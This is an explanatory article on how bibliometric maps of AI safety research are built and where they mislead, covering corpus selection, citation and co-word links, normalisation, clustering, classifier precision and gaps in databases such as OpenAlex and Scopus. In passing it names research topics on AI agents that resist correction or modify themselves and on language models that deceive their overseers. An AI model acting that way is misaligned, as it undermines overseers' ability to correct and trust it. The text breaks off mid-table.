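# What bibliometric mapping can and cannot reveal about the structure of AI safety research

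## What is a bibliometric map and how is it made?

A bibliometric map is a computer-drawn picture of a research field, based on the author names, titles, abstracts, keywords and reference lists in the field's publication records. Each point stands for a paper, author, journal or word, and points with strong connections in the records are generally close together. *A unified approach to mapping and clustering of bibliometric networks* (Waltman, van Eck and Noyons, 2010) lists the questions people use such maps to answer: what a field's main topics are, how the topics relate to each other, and how the field has developed over time.

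A bibliometric map builds groups from the connections between papers, unlike older schemes such as library classifications, which file each book under a predefined category. Petrovich's *Science mapping* traces the change to the 1960s, when Eugene Garfield's Science Citation Index began to record which journal articles cited which, data that nobody had before.

AI safety research aims to prevent unintended or dangerous behaviour of AI systems. Alignment research is the part that tries to make those systems pursue what people intend. AI ethics research deals with fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, who worried about superintelligent machines. They trace ethics, which attends to harms that deployed systems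 already cause, to critical theory and the social study of science. Usage varies, and *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) defines alignment research more broadly, as the whole effort to ensure that AI benefits humans, which would include much of AI ethics.

Funders, newcomers and critics want maps of this work for different purposes. For funders, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* argues that nobody can improve how resources are allocated without knowing how they are allocated now, and that most existing maps were too old to help. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* came out of a newcomer's month of learning the field from scratch. The newcomer had no good way to search for papers on a given technique or for usable datasets, and so had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read and tag thousands of papers. Among critics, Roytburg and Miller wanted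 to measure how far apart safety and ethics researchers had drifted. They built a network of authors from 6,442 conference papers, because a map of topics would not have answered their question.

### Choosing and cleaning the papers

The first step in making a bibliometric map is delineation, or deciding which publications belong to the field. These publications form the corpus from which the map is made. A mapmaker can use a database's existing subject categories, write a search query, or start from a core of known papers and follow the citations outward. Every method misses some relevant work and includes some irrelevant work, and Petrovich adds that there is no objective boundary to check the result against.

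Waltman and colleagues combined two of these routes for a map of information science. They took the articles and reviews published in 37 journals from 1999 to 2008, then added every publication that cited, or was cited by, at least five of them, for a total of 9,948 publications. The newcomer's AI safety database grew in a similar way, from about 350 papers to the roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Claude kept about 3,000 of those. According to the post, the database has too few blog posts because they seldom appear in the chain of references.

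The next step is to clean the data. Different researchers may share a name, or one may publish under several, and each reference must be matched to the work it cites. *Visualizing bibliometric networks* (van Eck and Waltman, 2014) describes software that first looks for a DOI, the standard identifier of a publication. If there is no DOI, the first author, year, volume and page number must all match exactly, so a misprinted page number can remove a link from the map.

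Most mapmakers then apply a threshold, the minimum number of citations, papers or occurrences an item needs to appear on the map. Waltman and colleagues kept the 1,242 publications, about one in eight, that had at least eight citations from within their set. The rest don't appear as points on the map, although their reference lists still helped to shape it.

### What citation links are evidence of

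The mapmaker now decides what the points, or nodes, will be and what will join them. The same records can yield several quite different networks.

The simplest link is a direct citation, an arrow from a newer paper to an older one. It is evidence that the older paper influenced the newer one, or at least that the citing author thought it worth mentioning. Because the arrows run back in time, they are useful for tracing a field's history, and van Eck and Waltman (2014) built *CitNetExplorer*, a program that arranges papers by year, for that purpose. But most pairs of papers in a corpus never cite each other, which is probably why mapmakers have usually preferred two indirect kinds of link.

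Bibliographic coupling links two papers that cite the same earlier work, and the strength of the link is the number of references they share. Kessler (1963), in *Bibliographic coupling between scientific papers*, automatically grouped a large number of papers by this rule and found a high degree of logical connection among the papers within a group. Co-citation links two works that later papers cite together, and the strength of the link is the number of papers that cite both. Small (1973) defined it in *Co-citation in the scientific literature*, with an example from particle physics, and Marshakova published the same idea that year.

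A small example with four new papers (1 to 4) and four older works (A to D) shows the difference. Papers 1 and 2 each cite A and B, paper 3 cites B and C, and paper 4 cites C and D.

| Co-citation of the older works | Strength | Coupling of the new papers | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 2 | 1–2 | 2 |
| B–C | 1 | 1–3 | 1 |
| C–D | 1 | 2–3 | 1 |
| | | 3–4 | 1 |

A and B score 2 because two papers cite them together. Papers 1 and 3 score 1 because B is the only source they share. The eight references produce two networks with no nodes in common. One is a chain linking A, B, C and D in that order, and the other is a triangle of papers 1, 2 and 3, with paper 4 linked to one of them. The chain relates older works by how later authors cite them, while the triangle and its extra link relate the new papers by the sources they share.

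The two networks also change differently over time. If a fifth paper appears next year and cites A and D, it creates a link between those two previously unlinked works and closes the chain into a ring. The links among papers 1 to 4 stay the same, because a reference list does not change after publication. *Mapping the Structure of Science*, a chapter on the early use of citation data, treats this fixity as the shortcoming of coupling, since the structure of science presumably changes. Co-citation maps have a different drawback, which matters in a young and fast-growing field. They cannot include a paper until someone cites it, while a coupling map can include it on the day it comes out.

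Neither link guarantees a shared subject. The same chapter describes how Small and his collaborator Griffith clustered the most cited documents in the Science Citation Index for the first quarter of 1972. Later papers had co-cited only 20,414 of the roughly 1.7 million possible pairs among 1,832 documents. Most of the clusters looked like recognisable specialties, but the largest, biomedicine, remained a jumble even when Small and Griffith required stronger links. Of the 31 documents in it with the highest co-citation rates, 29 described methods. Specialties with little else in common had been joined because they cited the same laboratory techniques. When they removed all the methods papers, the rest split into 74 clusters, each with the focus of a specialty. An AI safety corpus in which everybody cites the same few language-model papers could produce a similar jumble.

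### Links between people and between words

Co-authorship links join researchers who have written a paper together, which is evidence of collaboration. Roytburg and Miller chose them over citations because, they argue, writing together shows real engagement with another person's research, while citations are a noisy sign of it. That choice is reasonable for studying who works with whom, but it would miss two researchers who read each other closely for years without writing a paper together. Authorship customs also make these links less reliable. Petrovich mentions honorary authors who did none of the work, ghost authors who did some and got no credit, and a 2015 physics paper with some 5,000 authors. If every pair of co-authors gets a link, that one paper creates about 12.5 million links.

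Co-word links join terms that occur in the same title, abstract or keyword list, so they are evidence of shared vocabulary. Callon, Courtial and colleagues (1983), who were working in the sociology of science, introduced the method in *From translations to problematic networks*. Rip and Courtial (1984) applied it to ten years of a single journal in *Co-word maps of biotechnology*. For each pair of keywords, they divided the number of articles with both by the number with at least one, and drew a line between the two keywords if the result was at least 0.19. This left 22 of the 49 keywords for 1970 to 1974 off the map.

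Rip and Courtial liked the method partly because it works where people cite irregularly or not at all, for instance in reports and internal documents. This makes it attractive for AI safety, where research also appears in blog posts. But the method assumes that words mean the same thing to different groups of authors, and Roytburg and Miller give good reasons to doubt this. Safety researchers work on "interpretability" and ethics researchers on "transparency", but both are trying to deal with models whose workings nobody can see. Both communities also use "alignment", which safety researchers treat as a problem of control and ethics researchers as a problem of justice. A co-word map would tend to separate the work on opaque models and combine the two senses of alignment.

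A topic model also works from text, but it sorts whole documents into topics, using either their words or numerical representations of those words. It needs no citations, and its topics show which documents use similar language. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) applied one to alignment studies in language processing and obtained ten clusters, which partly matched labels the researchers had assigned by hand. The researchers then merged the clusters into seven broader headings, including safety constraints, personalisation, and bias and fairness, so the final list reflects both the algorithm and their own judgment.

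### From link counts to a picture

Raw link counts favour whatever is large. Petrovich gives the example of two university departments that do comparable work, one of which publishes ten times as much. The larger one will have about ten times as many co-citations with every other department in the discipline, and this says nothing about whom it resembles. Normalisation corrects for size by dividing the raw count by the frequency of the items it links. The version that Waltman and colleagues use, called association strength, is

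s(i,j) = 2m × c(i,j) / (c(i) × c(j)),

where c(i,j) is the number of links between items i and j, c(i) and c(j) are the total links of each, and m is the number of links in the whole network. In effect it compares the links a pair has with the links one would expect by chance, given how well connected each item is.

In the four-paper example, the co-citation network has four links. A has two of them, B three, C two and D one. The strength of A–B is therefore 8 × 2 / (2 × 3), or 2.67, that of B–C is 1.33, and that of C–D is 4. C–D is stronger than A–B, even though it rests on one paper and A–B rests on two, because D has no other connections. The formula is designed to have this effect, but it is also a good reason to keep very rarely cited items off a map. Bibliometricians have argued for decades about which formula to use, and according to Petrovich the choice can alter the map considerably.

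Clustering then puts each node into a group whose members have stronger links to one another than to the rest. The method of Waltman and colleagues scores a grouping by taking the normalised strength of every pair in the same cluster, subtracting a fixed amount (the resolution parameter) from each, and adding up the results. The computer looks for the grouping with the highest score. With the parameter at 1, the four older works split into A with B and C with D, which scores 4.67. Putting all four together would score 2, because each unlinked pair subtracts 1. Other values of the parameter can give more or fewer clusters. For the information science map, Waltman and colleagues tried several values, chose 2 because they were satisfied with the level of detail, and got 25 clusters.

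To draw the map, the software simulates forces between nodes. All nodes repel one another, linked nodes also attract each other in proportion to the strength of their link, and the software searches for the arrangement that best balances these forces. Distances on the map are approximate because it has to fit on a flat page. Petrovich gives the example of four points at equal distances from one another, like the corners of a triangular pyramid. No flat drawing can keep all those distances equal. Seen from above, the fourth point lands in the middle of the other three and looks closer to each of them than they are to one another. Two closely related items can also end up far apart because the page lacks the dimension that connects them.

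Flattening distorts every map, and some drawing techniques add further distortions. Multidimensional scaling, the older standard, tends to produce roughly circular layouts and to pull items with many links towards the centre. *A comparison of two techniques for bibliometric mapping* (2010) found no such artifacts in a newer technique, VOS, though VOS's developers made the comparison.

Some features of a map carry no information. Waltman, van Raan and Smart (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between the Engineering and Physical Sciences and the Health…*, point out that a reader can rotate a term map freely, because only the distances between terms matter and the axes have no meaning. An item's position at the top does not mean it is more advanced or more important than one at the bottom. On Rip and Courtial's maps, even the distances are mostly a matter of convenience. Rip and Courtial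 compare their maps to a plan of underground routes, which shows which stations connect but not how far apart they are.

Colours are also easy to overread. On a typical map, a node's colour shows the cluster the algorithm assigned it to. Each node gets only one colour, however many topics it covers, so a paper on the fairness of safety training would have a single colour. A sharp border between red and green may therefore run through a region where the links thin out only gradually. Colour can also represent other things. For example, Waltman, van Raan and Smart used it to show how often other researchers cited the papers containing each term.

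The last step is to interpret what each cluster is about. Software can propose labels from frequent words in the titles, but the work usually requires people who know the field. On the information science map, research on how people seek and retrieve information fell on the left and the quantitative study of publications on the right, a division that earlier studies had also found. Van Eck and Waltman recommend using maps alongside expert judgment. When the two conflict, they leave open whether the experts need to reconsider or the map has lost important information. A citation network, for example, records who cited whom but not why.

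## Which papers count as AI safety research?

Maps of AI safety research have started from as few as 200 papers and as many as 45,000. The smallest corpus is a hand-picked list in a 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers publish some of their work. The largest comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University that trained a program to recognise safety articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023.

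Other counts fall in between. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers, and Azmi and colleagues (2025) mapped 608 records from Scopus, a large database of academic literature. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post, reports 2,328 safety papers at three machine-learning conferences. Roytburg and Miller's author network is built from 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 are purely about safety and the rest are about ethics or both.

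| Corpus | Papers | Dates | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong list | 200 | Posted in 2026 | Picked by hand |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 | Searched up to November 2023 | Broad database search, then screening by readers |
| Azmi and colleagues | 608 | Published in 2025 | Search of Scopus |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 2,328 | Papers from 2019–2026 | Language model reads every title and abstract |
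| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 (2,874 purely safety) | Papers from 2020–2025 | Keyword lists, then a language model |
| ETO | about 45,000 | Articles from 2018–2023 | Trained classifier |

Part of this spread comes from the years and publications each study covered, but studies can also classify the same paper differently. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 conference papers, and matched 4,317 of them by title to papers in Roytburg and Miller's corpus. Of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled safety, *Whose Safety?* classified only 27.3% as safety, 31% as reliability and explainability, 32.1% as general machine learning and 9.6% as ethics. The two studies agreed much more on ethics, with 81.1% of the papers Roytburg and Miller had labeled ethics keeping that label.

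Silva attributes the gap to the definitions, although some of it may come from using different language models to sort the papers. Roytburg and Miller count technical work on making advanced AI robust, reliable and predictable. Silva deliberately used the narrower meaning in AI companies' own safety policies, which is protecting highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. A method that helps an image classifier cope with blurry photographs can count as safety research under the first definition but not the second. The disagreement is also concentrated at certain conferences. Silva put 96.6% of the matched papers under either ethics or safety at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, compared with 37.3% at NeurIPS, a general machine-learning conference.

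ETO defines AI safety research as work on getting AI systems to do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes robustness, explainability, testing and unwanted bias, so ETO counts as safety much of what Silva classifies as ethics. But the definition normally excludes research agendas, most work on privacy, and philosophical arguments about what fairness means, and public policy papers are unlikely to qualify. The larger corpora therefore do not include everything in the smaller ones.

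What counts as safety research also changes over time. Petrovich describes classifying research as a social process in which researchers, journals and evaluators keep renegotiating the boundaries. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, went from a safety topic to standard practice between 2021 and 2025. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025 on arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. If a map includes all these papers, one technique will dominate it, but excluding them means that safety research loses a topic whenever that topic succeeds.

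### How mapmakers find the papers

The simplest method is to search titles and abstracts for a phrase such as "AI safety". This finds work that researchers label with the field's name, but misses work on the same problems under other names. An early quantitative survey, *AI safety* (2020), addressed this by searching separately for eleven areas, including reward hacking, safe exploration, explainability and AI ethics. This captures more of the field, but someone has to choose the areas in advance. The search therefore cannot uncover a topic left off the list, and it cannot show whether ethics belongs to the field, because that was decided when the list was made.

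Short search terms also return unrelated papers that use the same word in a different sense. In biology, "alignment" means lining up DNA sequences to compare them, and in medical imaging it means overlaying two scans. The 2025 shallow review of alignment agendas drew on an arXiv search for "alignment", and according to its *Methodology*, the team had to filter out papers on sequence indexing. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), a study of safety tests for language models, needed a rule to exclude papers on jailbreaking iPhones.

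A broad search followed by screening accepts this noise at first and removes it afterwards. Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, some as general as "testing", "validation" and "transparency". Of 102,329 conference papers, 11,831 matched at least one. Screening with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, then cut these to the final 6,442. Screening could not recover relevant papers that contained none of the 216 keywords.

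An expert canon starts from work that people in the field already know. The 2025 shallow review collected more than 3,000 links from arXiv, forums and other people's reading lists, and kept about 800. A language model did some of the early filtering but left systematic gaps, so the team went through the links by hand. They then asked 10 friends in AI safety to review the draft and 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best. Experts like these are unlikely to mistake a paper on DNA alignment for AI safety research. They are more likely to overlook people outside their own circle, and the *Methodology* warns readers not to take an omission as strong evidence that a paper or researcher is irrelevant. The review also deliberately excludes policy and misuse, so nobody can use it to judge how much of that work exists.

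Choosing papers by organisation has a similar weakness. A commenter on Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which classified companies' blog posts, pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate site. The program that collected the posts probably missed that site.

Citation expansion, which produced the newcomer's database of AI safety papers, can find papers that use none of the expected words. But it will miss a group of researchers who neither cite the starting papers nor get cited by them, however relevant their work is. This is a problem for anyone studying whether the field contains separate communities, because the method favours papers already linked to the core.

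A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety research or not. They also wrote 83 rough rules, most of them based on keywords, venues or dates, and used the rules' combined outputs to train a statistical model. Other researchers relabelled 256 of the articles and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. When informed readers disagree about an article, no classifier can agree with all of them. The model will probably also be slow to recognise new topics, because the examples did not include their vocabulary.

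The newest method is to write a definition into a prompt and have a language model apply it to every title and abstract. The model can usually identify from context which kind of alignment a paper is about, which is why Silva preferred this method to keywords. Critics can also see the definition and dispute it. But because the model is given only the title and abstract, it will miss papers that discuss safety only in the main text. It may also accept papers that mention safety in the abstract but do little work on it. Silva tried to catch these by having a model check how central the safety concern was to each paper.

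### Why a small field is hard to pick out

Recall and precision measure how well a selection method works. Recall is the share of all safety papers that the method finds. Precision is the share of the papers it selects that are safety papers. A method can have excellent recall and poor precision, especially when what it looks for is rare.

Suppose a database holds 100,000 AI papers, of which 2,000 (2%) are about safety. A classifier with 90% recall finds 1,800 of these. It will also wrongly accept some of the other 98,000, and that share is its false-positive rate.

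| False-positive rate | Safety papers found | Other papers let in | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,800 | 490 | 79% |
| 1% | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |
| 5% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |

In general,

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)),

where r is the recall, b is the share of safety papers in the database (the base rate) and f is the false-positive rate. In the last row, the classifier has judged almost 95% of the 100,000 papers correctly. Even so, nearly three quarters of the resulting corpus is about something else, and the field looks more than three times as large as it is.

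Papers included by mistake can distort a map disproportionately because they tend to come in groups. A hundred stray papers on DNA alignment would share a vocabulary and cite many of the same works. A clustering algorithm could easily put them in their own cluster, which a reader might mistake for a branch of AI safety.

The 2% in the example is ETO's estimate of how much AI research is about safety. It is the share of AI articles that the classifier selected, including false positives, so the true share could be higher or lower. ETO tested the classifier on articles that staff had labelled and measured a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. But some of these articles came from safety-themed conferences and workshops, so safety research was much more common in the test set than in the literature at large. The published scores imply that about 31% of the test articles were safety research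 and that the classifier wrongly accepted about 13% of the others.

It cannot be making mistakes at that rate across the whole literature, because it selects only about 2% of AI articles. Most AI articles are presumably easier to rule out than the ones in the test. But to keep a precision of 73.1% at a base rate of 2%, it would have to wrongly accept no more than about 0.6% of the other articles. Someone would have to read a random sample of the articles it selected to find out whether it does, because the test cannot show this.

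Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 225 papers with known labels. The safety keywords found 90.67% of the safety papers, with a false-positive rate of 41.3%. The recall is probably inflated because the safety papers in the test came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords. The false-positive rate cannot hold for the whole corpus, because only 11.6% of the papers there matched any keyword. Despite these limitations, the results led Roytburg and Miller to add the language model as a second filter.

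Filtering twice in this way should raise precision much more than it lowers recall. In the last row of the table, the first filter leaves 6,700 papers, of which 27% are about safety. A second filter with the same recall and false-positive rate would keep 1,620 of the safety papers and only 245 of the others. Precision would rise to 87%, while recall would fall from 90% to 81%. Silva tried to limit that loss by telling the first model to keep doubtful papers, since the second stage could remove a paper but not bring one back. The first stage kept 3,172 safety papers, and the second kept 2,182 of them.

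The calculation assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. That is reasonable for homonyms, which can produce false matches in a keyword search but seldom mislead a reader. It is less reasonable for a disputed topic such as robustness, because if both filters use the same broad definition, the second will keep the papers that the first mistakenly included.

### What a search for "robust" brings in

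Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh set out to challenge the common view that AI safety is mainly about existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They asked which risks safety research addresses over the life of an AI system, from design to decommissioning, and what remedies it offers.

The search covered titles, abstracts and authors' keywords in Scopus and Web of Science, another large database, using a query built in layers. The first layer required a term such as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". The second required safe\*, robust\* or align\*, where the asterisk stands for any ending, so safe\* also finds "safer" and "safety". The last required a word connected with the design, deployment, operation or decommissioning of a system. "Model", "system" and "data" all qualified, so this layer probably removed few papers.

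Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search had found 2,666 unique papers by 1 November 2023. Snowballing through citations from 11 influential papers added another 117. They screened the titles and abstracts, then the full texts, and excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not include a clear need for safe AI in their motivation, or had results that applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 papers, about one in seven.

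A co-word map of terms that occurred at least 10 times had four clusters:

- The largest was about the reasons for safety research, with terms to do with people, health, society, trust and accountability.
- Another covered safe reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error while staying within set limits.
- A third covered supervised learning, mostly programs that learn to classify data from labelled examples, and how well they cope with noise and outliers.
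- The last covered adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a system, and defences against them.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also read the papers and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group, noise and outliers, includes work on classifiers that fail because of wrong labels or corrupted images. A lack of monitoring came second and system misspecification third. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, contains work on agents that modify themselves or resist correction, along with the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. The remedies were mostly practical, most commonly algorithms tested by experiment. About 10% of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs.

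Some researchers have concluded that AI safety research is a natural extension of ordinary safety engineering. Work on noisy data resembles reliability engineering, safe reinforcement learning resembles control theory, and defence against attacks resembles cybersecurity.

The search term robust\* may have produced much of this result. In statistics and machine learning, "robust" commonly describes a method that tolerates noise and outliers. A paper on a robust support vector machine, an older type of classifier, can therefore satisfy every layer of the query even if its author has never heard of AI safety. By contrast, the query finds a paper on language models that deceive their overseers only if the title, abstract or keywords contain one of the three stems; otherwise, the paper can be included only through snowballing. The supervised-learning cluster, with its support vector machines and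 random forests, is what one would expect robust\* to bring in.

The screening should have worked against this because it required a stated need for safe AI, but how well it worked depends on how strictly the reviewers applied that rule. The query also cannot explain everything, since lack of monitoring, which includes work on opaque models, came second although none of the three stems refers to it.

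A later study by the same two researchers, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), provides a partial test. It kept the 383 papers and added 1,397 from 35 laboratories and other organisations and from individual researchers, using the same exclusion rules. In this corpus of 1,780 papers, system misspecification replaced noise and outliers as the most common risk. It is unclear how much of this change came from the new sources, because the added papers also run to a later date, July 2025, and one of the researchers sorted the whole corpus again under a revised list of risks.

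The link with engineering was better supported. System misspecification includes poor modelling choices, overfitting to a particular dataset and faulty benchmarks, which are common problems in machine learning. A cleaner test would be to repeat the 2023 search without the term robust\*, apply the same screening and see which risks rank highest.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge several limits of their review. It is a snapshot of a fast-moving field. Because it focuses on peer-reviewed work, it leaves out forums such as LessWrong and much of what appears on arXiv, and snowballing recovered only some of the arXiv work. They also acknowledge that their own judgment affected the labels, but expect little harm because there were so many papers. That is not very reassuring, since a large number of papers evens out random errors but not a consistent bias.

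They also favor a broad definition for reasons besides the counts. They argue that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and provoke resistance to safety measures among people who doubt predictions of existential catastrophe. They still consider existential risk an important area of research and policy.

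Whether or not robust\* belongs among the search terms, the review shows that there is a substantial body of mostly peer-reviewed work on the safety of present-day systems, and that these papers give safety as a reason for the research. The review cannot measure this work's share of the field, because that share depends heavily on the choice of search terms.

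## What do bibliographic databases leave out?

A search can only find papers that the database holds. Scopus and Web of Science index only selected journals, books and conference proceedings. OpenAlex, a free database launched in 2022, includes almost any scholarly record it can find, including datasets and software. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, says it holds 464 million works, compared with about 90 million in Scopus. Around 192 million of the OpenAlex works have poorer records, and users can choose to exclude them.

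AI researchers also use Semantic Scholar, a free search engine and citation database from the Allen Institute for AI, and dblp, which lists computer-science papers by author and venue. arXiv holds preprints but does not index which papers cite which.

Different gaps in these databases affect different maps. A missing paper drops out of every map. A paper without its reference list can still appear on a co-word or co-authorship map, but it has no bibliographic coupling links and adds nothing to co-citation counts. Missing affiliations don't affect these maps, but they distort rankings of institutions and countries, and maps of collaboration between them. Missing abstracts mostly harm co-word maps, topic models and classifiers that select papers by their text. ETO combines five sources into a corpus of more than 280 million articles, and 51% of these have no abstract.

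### Conference papers and preprints

Much technical AI safety research appears at machine-learning conferences, which are harder to index than journals. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), a study of where language-processing researchers publish, needed several sources to assemble its 141,710 papers. dblp supplied much of the material from NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Few papers from the general machine-learning conferences came with DOIs.

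ICLR keeps all its accepted papers since 2013 on OpenReview, a site where conferences run peer review. Its proceedings have ISBNs, which identify whole volumes rather than individual papers, and only some years have page numbers. Where both DOIs and page numbers are missing, van Eck and Waltman's citation software would have little information for identifying a paper. FAccT publishes through the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which gives each paper a DOI. A map that relies on DOIs is therefore likely to record ethics papers at FAccT more completely than safety papers at ICLR.

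Workshop papers are even harder to find. dblp has entries for several ICLR workshops from 2019, but NeurIPS workshops generally publish no formal proceedings, so their papers usually appear in a database only if their authors also post them on arXiv.

Miura (2025), writing on OpenAlex's user forum, estimated that about 24% of arXiv's computer-science papers were missing from OpenAlex, most of them from 2007 to 2021. Miura suspected this was because arXiv did not start assigning DOIs until around 2022. This is one user's count, but if it is right, an OpenAlex map would have its largest gaps in the years when much of the early technical work on AI safety came out.

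A database's records can also change over time. OpenAlex moved to a new version, called Walden, in November 2025. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared the records for 2018 to 2024 before and after the move and found that the number labelled as conference publications had fallen by 42%, from 1.33 million to 0.77 million. Some of the missing records may have been relabelled, since the number of repository records rose more than sixfold. But anyone who filters by the conference label will get a smaller corpus than before.

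In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched Scopus for the phrases "AI safety" and "safe AI". Of their 608 records, 50 came from one Springer series of computer-science proceedings, 31 from a series of workshop papers and 17 from NeurIPS. Neither ICLR nor FAccT was among the sources with more than three records. Gaps in Scopus's coverage may partly explain this, but the choice of search phrases probably matters more. Someone could separate the two effects by looking up the titles of known safety papers in Scopus.

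### Company sites, forums and work in Chinese

A post on a company's site typically has no DOI, and no publisher sends its references to a database. Finke counted 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025 and 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, covering safety and other subjects. Google DeepMind had an index of 233 papers, starting in 2023. A database probably holds more of DeepMind's output than of OpenAI's or Anthropic's, although some of the posts are also available as preprints.

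The same applies to posts on the Alignment Forum, a LessWrong-linked site for technical alignment research, and to reports by government institutes and independent evaluators. Researchers may read and cite this work as much as any conference paper. A map that leaves it out will make universities look more central to the field than they are.

Some work in Chinese is also missing. ETO's Research Almanac, the online dashboard with its AI safety figures, counts only articles with an English title or abstract. ETO has also lost access to some China-based journals it used to cover, as have many other organisations outside China. Much Chinese research appears in English, so these gaps don't hide all of it. According to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026), Chinese institutions accounted for about 40% of author affiliations on the poster papers at ICLR 2026, across all topics. The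 losses are probably heavier in policy, law and philosophy, where authors are more likely to write for Chinese readers.

Some research never becomes public. ETO mentions military and commercial work, but cannot tell how much of it exists. Finke reports that safety researchers at Google DeepMind seem to have a harder time getting permission to publish. This is hearsay, but if it is true, a company's published share of safety research reflects its publication policy as well as its priorities.

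### References that disappear

OpenAlex's reference data look poor or good depending on which papers one checks. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (Culbert, Hobert and colleagues, 2024) reports how many references each database had linked to another of its own records, using data from 2023. Across the whole of each database, OpenAlex averaged 7.6 linked references per record, compared with 16.9 in Web of Science and 18.7 in Scopus. For 16.8 million recent publications that all three contained, OpenAlex averaged 34.9, compared with 33.4 in each of the others. OpenAlex's low overall average therefore comes from the records that only it holds.

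However, OpenAlex generally keeps a reference only if it also indexes the cited work. Scopus and Web of Science keep the whole list, which came to about 43 references per paper in the shared set. A reference to a forum post is therefore usually missing from OpenAlex, but researchers who map the field with Scopus can still count it if they can match the different ways authors cite the post.

In the earlier example, coupling joined all four papers in one network because paper 3 shared work B with papers 1 and 2 and work C with paper 4. Suppose B is a forum post that the database does not index. Papers 1 and 2 still share A, and papers 3 and 4 still share C, but nothing connects the two pairs. On the map they look like separate communities, although three of the four papers cite the same post.

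OpenAlex does not solve this problem, even though it indexes much more. Culbert and colleagues found that it held about 83% of the works that papers in the shared set cited from 1996 to 2022, roughly the same as Web of Science (82%) and less than Scopus (88%). Those papers evidently do not cite most of the additional material in OpenAlex.

OpenAlex also fails to link some references to works it holds. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) reports a manual check of 30 papers, 25 of which lacked some of their references in OpenAlex. OpenAlex had indexed 44% of the works cited in the missing references. The sample is small and not about AI, but this kind of error could occur in any field.

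Combining databases can recover some missing references. Haupka (2025), in *Is Semantic Scholar suitable for enriching references in OpenAlex?*, compared about 37 million journal articles and found an average of 25.5 linked references per article in OpenAlex and 23.3 in Semantic Scholar, but Semantic Scholar had more for about 9 million of the articles. It also had about 14% more for the ACM's journals, which is encouraging for maps of computing research, although the comparison did not include conference papers such as those at FAccT.

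Preprints are also a problem because other papers may cite either the preprint or the published version. According to Miura, OpenAlex records the two sets of citations separately. A paper with five citations to each version has ten in all, but it would fall below a threshold of eight citations unless the mapmaker merged the records.

### Papers without an institution

The share of papers with a recorded institution varies widely between conferences. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) reports this share for one large collection of conference papers: almost 100% at AAAI (a general AI conference), 74% at NeurIPS and ICLR, 70% at ICML, and 35% at ACL (the main language-processing conference). A ranking made from these records would favor institutions that publish mostly at AAAI. To limit such errors, the study ranks institutions using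 only conferences with more than 50% coverage.

The large databases also have incomplete affiliation data. *Red alert* (2025) found millions of Scopus records that list an affiliation but no explicit country. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) examined why the two databases credit German institutions with different papers. It found that OpenAlex had no affiliation text for any author in 1,069 of the cases where only Scopus linked a paper to an institution. In another 766, the address named a department, a shared centre or a related organisation, or mentioned the institution in an unclear context.

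OpenAlex's coverage of affiliations has also fallen sharply for recent work. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined 13.5 million journal articles from 25 publishers. In September 2025, OpenAlex had an institution for 95% of the articles from 2023 but only 61% of those from 2025. After OpenAlex moved to a new version, Walden, these figures dropped to 84% and 54%, and the figure for Elsevier's 2025 articles was 6.3%. Jahn suspects this is because some publishers do not pass affiliations to Crossref, where they register DOIs, and because Walden had technical faults.

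OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports that repairs have since restored institutions for about 20 million works, though missing country codes still needed fixing. A ranking made from OpenAlex in December 2025 could therefore differ from one made a few months later, even if nobody published anything in between.

The opposite error is to credit one author with other people's papers. Culbert and colleagues found some authors with Chinese names linked to more than 10,000 publications each, presumably because OpenAlex had merged different people. OpenAlex has since split about 3.2 million such profiles. On a co-authorship map, a merged author would appear to connect research groups that have never worked together.

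### Who leads depends on the source

The Scopus study and ETO's latest figures have only one institution in common among their top five.

| Azmi and colleagues, 1995 to June 2025 | Papers | ETO, 2019–2024 | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Louisville | 25 | Carnegie Mellon University | 646 |
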